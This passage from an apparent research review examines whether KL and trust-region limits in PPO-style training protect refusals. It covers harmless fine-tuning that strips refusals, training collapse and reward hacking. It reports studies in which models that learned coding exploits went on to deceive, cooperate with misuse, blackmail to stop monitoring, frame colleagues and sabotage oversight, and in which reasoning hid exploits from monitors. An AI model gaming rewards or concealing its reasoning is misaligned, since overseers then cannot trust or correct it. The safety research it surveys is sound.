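Even if such safety prompts made up 1% of the batch, the average KL would be only 0.0067 nats, still within the limit.

The step damages refusals in this example because the output on the safety input is ten times as sensitive to the weight that training changes. If the safety input were $(0, 1)$, the same step would not change refusals. Large side effects are therefore possible but not necessarily likely, and only measurements on real models can show how common they are.

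### How the natural gradient enlarges weakly constrained steps

The natural gradient multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the training Fisher matrix, so it takes large steps in directions where that matrix is small but not zero. Suppose half of the training inputs are $(1, 0)$ and half are $(0, 0.1)$, so that $w_2$ has little effect on the policy's training outputs. The safety input is now $(0, 1)$, where the policy's output depends only on $w_2$, and the refusal rate is again 95%. On both training inputs, the first action's advantage is 1 unit lower than the second's.

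The gradient for $w_2$ is proportional to 0.1 and its Fisher entry to $0.1^2$. Dividing one by the other gives a step proportional to $1/0.1$, so the weaker a weight's influence on the training data, the further the natural gradient moves it. With a training KL of 0.010 nats, three methods give these results:

| Method | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | −0.40 | −0.04 | 94.8% |
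| Adam, without gradient noise | −0.40 | −0.40 | 92.7% |
| Natural gradient | −0.28 | −2.84 | 52.5% |

The same property lets the natural gradient keep improving a policy in rarely visited states. Here it changes $w_2$, which matters little on the training data but a great deal on other inputs. If the training data did not involve $w_2$, its gradient would be zero and none of the three methods would move it. When the data involves $w_2$ only slightly, damping helps by shrinking the natural gradient's step along it. Adding 0.001 to the diagonal of the Fisher matrix would cut the ratio of the two steps from 10 to about 5.5.

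Adam, PPO's usual optimiser, is less prone to this problem, but in the example it still moves $w_2$ ten times as far as the ordinary gradient does.

### Can harmless training drift into sensitive directions?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety Fisher matrix to explain why supervised fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals. It defines the damage to a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal responses. If the safety-trained model matches the ideal distribution exactly, this damage equals the KL from that model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the skill's prompts.

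A step in a random direction would do almost no damage. If refusals depend on 10 directions out of a billion, only about one part in 100 million of the step's squared length falls along them. Real fine-tuning does far more harm than that. Springer and colleagues explain the difference with three conditions, which they call the *alignment instability condition*:

- A few directions, each with a large eigenvalue, account for nearly all of the safety Fisher matrix. (An eigenvalue measures how fast the KL grows along its direction.)
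- The fine-tuning gradient $g$ starts out almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The gradient turns towards them as the parameters move.

The third condition comes from the second-order expansion of the training path,

$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3),$$

where $t$ is training time. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $(\nabla g)\,g$ can have one. For example, take the training loss $-w_1 - \kappa w_1 w_2$ and suppose that refusals depend only on $w_2$. At the starting point, where both weights are zero, the loss has no slope along $w_2$, so training moves only $w_1$. Once $w_1$ has grown to about $t$, the loss slopes along $w_2$ as well, and $w_2$ grows to about $\kappa t^2/2$. The KL on safety prompts is proportional to $w_2^2$ and hence to $t^4$.

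The paper's main result is that damage under the three conditions grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. Damage of 0.0001 nats after 10 steps would become 1 nat after 100, so a developer who checked only the first 10 steps would see almost none of it.

The proof has a gap because its quadratic approximation of the KL has an error of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the lower bound can be negative where the law should apply. The argument works if training has no first-order effect on the responses to safety prompts. Their log-probabilities then change in proportion to $t^2$, and the KL, which is about half the mean square of those changes, grows as $t^4$. With even a slight first-order effect, the KL initially grows as $t^2$.

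The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps on one fixed, smooth loss, whereas PPO's objective changes with every batch. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the law holds only when the gradient's turn towards them outweighs the rotation. Springer and colleagues call the damage inevitable under their conditions, but they did not measure the third condition in any model because it requires second derivatives that take too much computation.

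Their experiments test other parts of the account. They estimated the safety Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses, one weight matrix at a time, and a few eigenvalues dominated each estimate. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the method guarantees some concentration, but not that a few of those 100 will dominate.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven small datasets and had another language model rate the harmfulness of their replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised the score from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama. With 100 openly harmful examples, the scores were 3.98 for Qwen and 4.51 for Llama.

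An "overlap score" puts the total weight change into the quadratic form of the safety Fisher matrix. After full fine-tuning, it mostly separated the damaging datasets from the benign ones. It missed a set of 100 ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their effect on safety, and that raised Llama's harmfulness score to 3.70. The overlap score also showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Because the score is computed from the weights after training, it can flag a finished model but cannot screen a dataset before training. None of these experiments measured whether damage grows as $t^4$.

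### Refusals lost after 100 harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, locate the failure in a model's last layers. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave each extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. After this training, none of the harmful requests in their main benchmark succeeded. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. For the versions with 256 safety examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded was:

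| Fine-tuning method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85.7% | 74.8% | 72.4% | 69.4% |
| LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 77.6% | 67.3% | 18.7% | 52.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 gradient steps. More safety training helped Llama somewhat, but the version trained on 10,000 safety examples still had a failure rate of 59.6%. The failure rate of a version that learned to refuse through DPO rose from 0% to 67.0%.

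The other two methods limit the damage for a while. LoRA restricts the possible weight changes, but its protection weakened with more data. Sharpness-aware training looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. It worked well for Qwen at 100 examples, but for Llama it reduced the failure rate only from 85.7% to 77.6%.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damages safety far more than general ability. The Qwen results support this, since Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 74.0% to 70.9% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Llama's score fell from 66.5% to 52.5%, so broader damage may partly explain why it refuses less.

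To explain the failures, they compared Fisher matrices for refusals and for science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49.1% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27.1% for science. The difference was smaller by another measure, with about 8 important directions for safety and 11 for science. Safety training lowered the largest safety eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. After 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one of the last layer's weight matrices had risen 11.2-fold for safety and 1.2-fold for science. The values in the middle layers had fallen further.

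These figures need careful interpretation because they come from an empirical Fisher matrix that uses a written refusal as the label. Its values shrink as the refusal becomes more probable. In a two-action state, raising the refusal probability from 50% to 95% lowers the empirical value a hundredfold, from 0.25 to 0.0025, but lowers the true Fisher value only to 0.0475. Much of the flattening may therefore just reflect that the model had learned to refuse. Similarly, a fall in refusals from 95% to 83% would raise the empirical value 11.6-fold. The choice of label less easily explains why the value rose in the last layers and fell in the middle ones.

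Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the final layer's activation at the position where the response begins restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal over compliance. This is weak evidence of where the damage arose, because the model computes the response's first token directly from that activation. Replacing it would restore nearly all of the preference even if the damage were in an earlier layer.

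The recovery experiments are stronger evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests. Ten safety examples brought the failure rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the response with an apology reduced Llama's failure rate from 85.7% to 34.9%, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with more safety training. As in the earlier experiments on the first few tokens, much of the change was in how the model began its response.

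### Where the two accounts disagree

Both papers conclude that safety depends on a few directions, but they describe the safety-trained model differently. Springer and colleagues theorize that the sharp directions exist from the start and that training drifts into them. Guo and colleagues find that safety training leaves the model flat, and that sharpness returns in the last layers during fine-tuning. They measured sharpness only before and after fine-tuning, so its rise could be a result of the loss of refusals rather than the cause.

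They also disagree about how the damage starts. Springer and colleagues focus on gradients that initially have almost no effect on safety. Guo and colleagues tested a related idea by selecting the 100 harmless examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. For the Llama version with 256 safety examples, the failure rate was 54.2% with these examples and 83.0% with random ones. Direct conflict between gradients therefore explains some of the damage. The rest could come from curvature, or from a direct effect that similarity to harmful data does not capture.

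Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by recording the KL on safety prompts after every early step and plotting it against training time on logarithmic axes. A direct effect would give a slope of 2, while curvature alone would give a slope of 4. Neither paper includes such a plot.

The evidence from both papers comes from supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues list PPO-based training among the methods they did not evaluate. Their full fine-tuning also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 50 times the rate in the *EPIC* experiments with reinforcement learning. More importantly for trust regions, neither paper reports the KL on the fine-tuning data. The experiments show that a little harmless training can remove refusals, but not that it can do so while the KL on that training data stays small.

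### Does KL on the new task predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues offer the best evidence that the KL on training data is informative about other inputs. In addition to proving their theorem about the closest successful policy, they looked for a measurement that predicts *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during training on a new task. The best predictor was the KL from the original model to the trained one, averaged over inputs from the new task, which can be computed without any data from the old tasks.

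The strongest result comes from a small image classifier. The researchers first trained it both to label clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, with any digit of the right parity counting as correct. They then trained it further on digits only and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothes. Across hundreds of runs with reinforcement learning and supervised learning, a quadratic curve in the KL fit the amount of forgetting with $R^2 = 0.96$, compared with 0.93 for the KL in the other direction and 0.80 for total variation distance.

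One of the weaker predictors is close to the safety Fisher matrix. Shenfeld and colleagues weighted the parameter changes by a Fisher matrix computed on inputs from the old task. The weighted changes explained only 58% of the variation. For small enough steps, the full quadratic form should closely track the KL on the old task, so probably either the runs moved too far for the approximation to hold or the weighting left out interactions between parameters.

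For language models the fit was looser, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The models were versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use. Those trained with GRPO kept almost all of their performance on other benchmarks, even without a KL penalty. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and following instructions, but not refusals. The paper does not explain the mechanism linking KL to forgetting.

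Chen, Razin and colleagues found a weaker relation in *Retaining by Doing* (2026). They trained Llama and Qwen models to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety benchmarks. The correlation between the KL on the new task and this drop was 0.52, so a straight-line fit has an $R^2$ of 0.27.

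In individual runs, a model with a smaller KL can lose more on other tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions reached a KL of 3 nats from its starting point and lost 14 points on other tasks. When the same model learned arithmetic with GRPO, it reached 35 nats and lost 0.9 points.

### Why one correlation is 0.96 and the other 0.52

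The two findings are consistent if the ratio of damage elsewhere to KL on the new task differs from task to task. This ratio is the ratio of the two Fisher forms. All runs of the image classifier started from the same kind of model and learned the same task, so their updates probably pointed in similar directions and had similar ratios. In that case, KL measures how far each run moved in roughly the same direction. Chen and colleagues pooled three tasks and two model families, which could have very different ratios.

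Their published figures for the two smallest models support this explanation. The correlation over all 18 runs is again 0.52, but within a single task it is much higher:

| Training task | Runs | Correlation of KL with drop |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.75 |
| General knowledge | 6 | 0.90 |
| Arithmetic | 6 | 0.90 |

Each task had only six runs, and much of the correlation comes from GRPO, which always had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. In four of six comparisons between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger KL caused the smaller drop.

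Both research groups attribute the low forgetting under reinforcement learning to *on-policy data*, which are responses generated by the current model. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a KL limit could explain it. They updated the model immediately after generating each group of responses, so clipping never applied. Removing the reference penalty made little difference except for Llama models learning to follow instructions, so in the other cases the models kept their abilities without a trust region.

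Shenfeld and colleagues argue that the original model's correct responses follow the distribution of the closest fully successful policy. Chen and colleagues trained on such responses and still saw substantial forgetting, perhaps because five samples per prompt represent that distribution poorly. Forgetting was mild or absent when they generated fresh responses at the start of each pass through the prompts.

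*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a reason for the difference. In its theoretical model, reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that the base model already has and that works on the training problems, while supervised learning strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. Forgetting under supervised learning then depends on how well the model that wrote the demonstrations matches the model being trained. When both were fine-tuned on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B. On one hard science test outside the training domain, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

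### Refusals after reinforcement learning

A model's average scores on old tasks can stay level while its refusals change, so safety has to be measured separately. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen models on 1,418 harmful or sensitive prompts from five sets after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. They report that this training improved reasoning and maintained or improved safety. This is encouraging for tasks with checkable answers, and it contrasts with what Guo and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning.

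The paper's theory is less informative than its experiments. It proves that the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty is as safe on a given prompt as the reference policy if success and safety are statistically independent on that prompt. A harmful prompt that earns no reward meets this condition, because the optimal policy for it is the reference policy. But the proof assumes that training can set the policy for each prompt separately. In the two-weight example, the safety input also earns no reward, yet its refusals fall from 95% to 72% because both inputs share a weight.

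When success and safety are not independent, the paper bounds the change in safety by the square root of the $\chi^2$ divergence, another measure of distance between the new policy and the reference. This bound is often too loose to help. For example, if training raises the frequency of a behaviour from 10% under the reference to 100%, the bound is 3, but safety ranges from 0 to 1 and so can change by at most 1.

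Even a KL on the relevant prompts would measure only how much the model changed, not whether it kept its abilities. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, defined the KL on the old tasks and compared a model after supervised training with the same model after further reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model had a larger KL from the original but kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model relied on for a chemistry task, compared with 52% after supervised training alone. The result comes from one 3-billion-parameter model, and the KL after reinforcement learning includes changes from the supervised stage.

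To find out whether a limit on training KL can serve as a safety limit, researchers would have to measure the KL on the training prompts, the KL on a fixed set of safety prompts, and the number of refusals at every update of a PPO or GRPO run. If the ratio of the two KLs stayed similar across tasks and models, developers could set the training limit low enough to protect refusals. If the ratio varied as much as it seems to for forgetting, based on Chen and colleagues' figures, developers would have to measure it again for every new task, including tasks whose rewards teach a model to misbehave.

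## When have PPO-style updates still produced harmful shifts?

In some PPO-style runs, both in control tasks and in language-model training, the policy moved far outside the clipping interval despite the clipping, and performance collapsed. In other runs, training seemed to go well because the reward rose, but the language models were learning to cheat, and some of them then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Researchers have rarely published the per-update KL for runs where models learned to cheat, so it is usually unclear whether those updates stayed within a trust region.

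### Collapse on Atari games and simulated robots

Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, asked why clipping does not prevent the sudden loss of performance seen in some long PPO runs. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks with the usual networks and settings. They varied the number of passes over each batch and ran each configuration with five random seeds. They tracked the *feature rank*, the number of directions that account for 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer's activations. When the rank is very low, the network represents different states in almost the same way.

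The rank fell in five of the six games, in all four robot tasks with ReLU units, and in three of the four robot tasks with another type of unit. Performance collapsed in three games and three robot tasks. The collapse happened sooner with more passes per batch, but it also happened with fewer passes if training went on long enough.

In a fully collapsed network, every unit in the last hidden layer is dead, meaning its output no longer varies with the state. Only the output layer's constant terms still affect the action probabilities, so the policy gives the same, nearly uniform distribution in every state. Developers often check for collapse by looking for a drop in the policy's randomness, but that check would have missed the problem here because the randomness was high.

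Clipping failed badly around the collapse. Among sampled actions whose ratios had fallen below the clipping interval, the average ratio dropped far below the interval's lower limit. Moalla and colleagues explain this with the drift condition from *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, under which other samples' gradients keep pushing a ratio after clipping has zeroed its own sample's gradient. When the network represents all states in nearly the same way, their gradients point along nearly the same line, so samples from any state can push the ratios in every other state.

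A version of their toy example with only one feature shows the effect. The log-odds of a good action are the feature times a weight $w$, and the feature is 1 in state X and 3 in state Y. With $w = -1$, the action has a probability of 0.269 in X and 0.047 in Y. Training raises $w$, and the ratio in Y reaches 1.2 first. Samples from X then keep raising $w$ until the ratio in X is also 1.2. By that point, the action's probability in Y is 0.098 and its ratio is 2.06. If the feature had opposite signs in the two states, raising the action's probability in one would lower it in the other, although the action is good in both.

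The collapsed policies did not recover, and their networks had lost much of their ability to learn. When the researchers trained saved copies of the networks to imitate a randomly initialised network, copies from around the collapse did far worse than earlier ones.

Clipping failed to keep the ratios within bounds in these runs, but this may not have been the initial cause of the problem. Moalla and colleagues found no significant relation between the feature rank and the ratios while the rank was high. The ratios became extreme only when the rank was very low. They conclude that poor representations and the loss of the trust region make each other worse.

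An experiment in *No Representation, No Trust* supports the idea that the representation matters. It added a penalty on how much each update changed the inputs to the hidden units, without tuning the penalty's strength. The probability ratios then exceeded the clipping limits by less, and performance no longer collapsed on the two Atari games for which the paper reports this test in most detail. Resetting Adam's running averages after each batch also helped, but did not reliably prevent collapse.

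The networks in these experiments were small and, unlike language models, had no normalisation layers. Language-model training can also collapse, but the best-documented cause is different.

### When the sampling and training software disagree

Large training systems use one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Because of small numerical differences, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, as in the earlier mixture-of-experts example from Li and colleagues. When generation and training run in parallel, the generating program may also be using older parameters.

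PPO's "old policy" can therefore mean either the distribution that the sampling software used or the one that the training software computes from the same parameters. Many open-source implementations use the recomputed version for clipping, which hides the mismatch between the two. Suppose the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training software recomputes it as 0.6, and an update lowers it to 0.55. The ratio to the recomputed probability is 0.92, so clipping does nothing, even though the ratio to the original sampling probability is 0.61, well outside the usual clipping interval.

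Clipping can also let through very large gradients that come from the mismatch alone. If the sampling software gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900 before any update. If the token's advantage is negative, PPO's minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token's gradient gets a weight of 900. (Li and colleagues make this point with the two probabilities swapped, which would give a ratio of about 0.001.)

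In the paper that introduced DPPO, Qi and colleagues tested how much the mismatch matters. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should train it to solve all of them. In each round, they used eight responses to each of 64 problems and took four gradient steps. They chose a low-precision number format to make instability easier to see.

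| Limit on the update | Probabilities used for the limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Collapse |
| None, with ratios capped at 3 in the gradient (CISPO) | – | Earlier collapse |
| Ratio clipping (MiniRL) | Recomputed | Collapse |
| DPPO's KL mask | Recomputed | Collapse |
| DPPO's KL or total variation mask | Sampling software's | Stable, near-perfect reward |

In the runs that collapsed, the disagreement between the two programs grew during training until the reward fell. Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is still necessary at the small learning rates, near $10^{-6}$, that language-model developers often use. The comparison between the two versions of DPPO's KL mask is especially informative because they differ only in the probabilities used for the limit.

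The next experiments tested how small a restriction could keep training stable. Training stabilised when the method with no limit was changed to block a token's gradient only if its response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 since sampling. It did not stabilise when the threshold was raised to 0.8, or when the fall was measured from the recomputed probability instead. At most 0.5% of updates exceeded the 0.5 threshold, and the reward became more erratic as their share rose.

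A limit on average KL could easily allow such updates. When a token's probability falls by 0.5, the KL from the old policy to the new one in that state is at least 0.53 nats. If 0.5% of tokens had a KL of 0.53 nats and the rest had zero, the average would be only 0.0027 nats, well within TRPO's limit of 0.01.

Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a high-probability token damages the model's knowledge. The experiment does not test this explanation, but it does show that a few large reductions in probability can ruin a run, at least for this model and number format.

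Ratio clipping can still fail when it uses the sampling software's probabilities. All methods used those probabilities in five larger experiments, four of them with 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models. GRPO with clipping collapsed in one experiment and CISPO in another, while DPPO stayed stable in all five.

### Stable training with a flawed reward

A collapse in task reward shows up on the reward curve, and the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. Misbehaviour is harder to notice when a model learns to exploit a flawed reward, because the curve keeps rising and the run looks successful.

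A more stable algorithm can make this kind of failure happen sooner. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended requests, with another language model supplying the reward. Between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3 with DPPO and from 36.7 to 45.2 with GRPO. The DPPO model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answers to general requests, rose from 59.4% before training to 80.9% at step 150. At later checkpoints the AlpacaEval scores fell while the reward kept rising, which Qi and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. DPPO's mask applied throughout, but it does not distinguish real improvements from exploited flaws in the reward.

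Even when the reward is accurate, the average can also rise while the policy gets worse at some questions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a run in which, after 250 steps, the policy kept improving on the easiest questions but got worse at hard ones. The paper also reports that the size of the gradient increased as reward hacking set in. Training code already computes this quantity, so monitoring it might give developers some warning.

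### Training o3-mini to give wrong answers

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious or deceptive in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. The first demonstrations used supervised fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning can have the same effect.

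Researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini on requests about code, health, law or car maintenance. In each area, one automated grader rewarded inaccurate or insecure answers and another rewarded good ones. The researchers then asked the trained models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do if they ruled the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

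Models rewarded for bad answers became increasingly misaligned during training. They also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the latest checkpoint with fewer than 5% incoherent answers and found significant misalignment in many of the areas. Some models mentioned adopting a different character, such as a "bad boy", in their written reasoning.

The result is striking because the model had so little information to learn from, only a score for each of its own answers. In supervised fine-tuning, it would have seen thousands of complete bad answers and might have copied a malicious attitude from them. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify in training, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

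The starting policy also mattered. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, but safety training made no meaningful difference in the supervised experiments, which used GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when a model learns from its own responses. This agrees with the earlier evidence that what reinforcement learning can strengthen depends largely on the strategies a policy already samples.

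The graders in this experiment deliberately rewarded bad answers, so the training reinforced the behavior it was meant to. The harm was in how far the change spread. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit the tests in real coding tasks. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, but they were more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Reward hacking that spreads to other misconduct

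*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reported a broader harmful shift. As later replications describe it, models learned to exploit weaknesses in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real training, then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. Outside researchers do not know the details of Anthropic's models and training system, so open replications are a better source on KL's role.

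*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports such a replication, carried out at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It used four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and programming problems with three deliberate weaknesses that let a program pass the tests without solving the task. In one setting, the prompt described the weaknesses and told the model not to use them. In another, the models were first trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the exploits, which the prompt did not mention.

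Models whose prompt described the weaknesses learned to exploit them under most settings, despite the instruction. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack but neither GPT-OSS model did. Misconduct elsewhere was less consistent. In the most sensitive test, the model played a trading assistant that could expand its own role by framing a human colleague. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials, and a model from a second run of the same setup did so in 39%. On the other tests, these two models misbehaved in 10% of trials or fewer. A control model, trained the same way but without the weaknesses, also drifted slightly towards misconduct. With the documents and the prompt combined, the largest GPT-OSS model scored significantly lower for misconduct than it had before training.

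In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a clearer effect in a single model. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions failed and exploits passed. They ran each prompted condition five times, including a control in which they had fixed the weaknesses that the exploits relied on. Misconduct rose when the model started to hack and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. The misconduct covered deception, cooperation with misuse, blackmail to prevent monitoring, and framing a colleague.

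The training prompt had a large effect on misconduct scores. When the prompt described hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but its misconduct score stayed close to that of models that had never hacked. This technique, called *inoculation prompting*, had also worked for Anthropic, but Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from it. Jose and Stastny then tried conveying the same message through synthetic documents before training. The models came to describe hacking favourably but had higher misconduct scores (0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1) than models without the documents (0.25 to 0.36).

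These comparisons make it doubtful that limiting the size of the policy change would control the spread of misbehavior. The models with and without the inoculation prompt learned the same exploits from the same reward, so a large difference in KL seems unlikely to explain why only one group misbehaved elsewhere. The meaning the prompt gave to the exploits is a more plausible explanation, but confirming it would require knowing the KL of both groups.

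Reward hacking does not always lead to broader misconduct. Other researchers trained large open models, without a KL penalty, on a more varied set of exploitable coding tasks. The models hacked often, including on some new tasks, but showed almost no misconduct unrelated to reward. Khalifa and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning on their arithmetic puzzles spread hacking beyond the original type of task, which is a narrower effect than becoming malicious in general.

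### Does a stronger KL penalty help?

Golechha and colleagues varied the coefficient of the reference penalty in the setting where the prompt described the weaknesses. Models learned to hack faster with smaller coefficients, but most still learned with a coefficient of 0.02. For some of the runs with the most serious misconduct, they published these rates:

| Model | KL coefficient | Average over six tests | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
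|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 0 | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B | 0.02 | 4.3% | 2% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B | 0 | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |

The penalty made no visible difference to misconduct in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. But the researchers selected these runs for their bad behaviour, so the table does not show the penalty's average effect.

The penalty did change the models' written reasoning. In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up with runs that differed only in whether they had the penalty, covering three random seeds of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model and one run of Qwen-2.5-32B. The models learned to hack either way, but with the penalty, their reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem while the final program used an exploit. In the Qwen run, the reasoning did not match the program in about 70% of cases without the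 penalty and nearly 100% with it.

The likely mechanism is that the KL penalty applies to every token, including the reasoning. The reference model's reasoning describes honest problem-solving, so every token that discusses an exploit adds to the KL. The exploits were simple enough for a model to write without discussing them first, so the reward did not depend on the reasoning, and even a weak penalty could pull the reasoning back towards the reference. At a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the loss. The KL on reasoning tokens was much lower in runs where the reasoning concealed the exploit, so the runs whose reasoning stayed closer to the reference were harder to monitor.

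The results of two changes to the training support this account. When the penalty applied only to the final program, the rate of mismatched reasoning fell by about half. When the researchers kept the full penalty but also subtracted reward for mismatched reasoning, almost all the reasoning became accurate.

The same study contains the best evidence that a penalty can reduce the spread of misconduct. Models whose reasoning openly described their exploits had about three times the misconduct rate of models whose reasoning concealed them. The penalty made concealment more common, so it was associated with less misconduct elsewhere. But the misconduct rate was high again in the run that kept the penalty and rewarded accurate reasoning, so staying close to the reference was not enough to prevent misconduct. The researchers suspect that a model that reasons about its exploits absorbs the bad behaviour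 more deeply, whereas one that does not may only memorise a trick.

If that is right, developers have to choose between hacking that they can see in the reasoning and hacking that generalizes less. But the evidence is thin. The environments had only three exploits, which worked on every problem. The 7-billion-parameter model in the table also does not fit the pattern, because its reasoning was much less accurate with the penalty but its misconduct rate was the same. The runs used GRPO's form of the penalty, which restrains very rare tokens only weakly, so a penalty in the reward might have done better.

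In theory, a stronger KL penalty does not favour an honest solution over a hack with the same reward, as Li and colleagues note in *Wrong the Same Way*. A reward that distinguishes the two can help. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that training on the Countdown-Code puzzles with only the flawed check as the reward ended in hacking. When they multiplied that reward by a second network's estimate of how likely an answer was to come from a set of demonstrations, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, with little hacking. Their method also includes a KL penalty, which they describe as generally less effective than the second network at keeping answers similar to the demonstrations.

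A strong enough penalty will stop hacking that the reference model rarely shows, but it may also stop useful learning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested penalties that keep an agent close to a known safe policy in the states it visits as well as the actions it takes. When the best policy under the true reward was far from the safe one, a penalty strong enough to suppress hacking also suppressed the real improvement. Across ten random seeds and two measures of divergence, often no coefficient prevented hacking while still allowing that improvement.

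### Which runs stayed within a limit?

The experiments show different things about the divergence limit. The table includes two from earlier sections because they are the clearest cases in which the measured divergence stayed within the limit.

| Experiment | Harm | Divergence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games and robots (Moalla and colleagues) | Permanent loss of performance | Broken |
| Mathematics with mismatched software (Qi and colleagues) | Collapse of the reward | Broken or absent |
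| Robots trained without clipping | Lower rewards, then instability | Held, for the average KL |
| Teacher that learned to stay silent | Poor teaching | Held, for the total KL from the reference |
| DPPO with a learned reward (Qi and colleagues) | Worse answers at a higher reward | KL not reported |
| o3-mini rewarded for bad answers (Wang and colleagues) | Broad misalignment | KL not reported |
| Coding exploits (Golechha and colleagues, UK AISI) | Hacking, some misconduct elsewhere | Per-update KL not reported |
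| Coding exploits (Jose and Stastny) | Hacking and broad misconduct | KL not reported |
| Puzzles with a flawed check (Damani and colleagues) | Hacking | Per-update KL not reported |

In the two experiments where a limit held, the policy got worse even though its KL stayed small, but neither experiment involved dangerous behaviour. We can't tell whether a limit held in the experiments that did. Golechha and colleagues recorded the KL and the probability ratios during training, but they compared misconduct across penalty coefficients rather than measured KL values. The coefficient is a poor substitute for the KL because the same coefficient can lead to very different divergences, depending on the reward and the length of the run.

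The reported behaviour gives a lower bound on the missing KL figures. Jose and Stastny's standard runs lasted 24 steps, and the models that learned to hack ended up hacking almost every time. Suppose the rate rose from 1% to 99%. The Fisher–Rao distance between those rates is 2.74, so the KL over a whole response must have averaged at least about 0.0065 nats per step. For a 1,000-token response, that is 0.0000065 nats per token. A developer who watched only the per-token average could see a value that small at every step while the model went from almost never hacking to almost always hacking.

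## Which constraints say more about behaviour?

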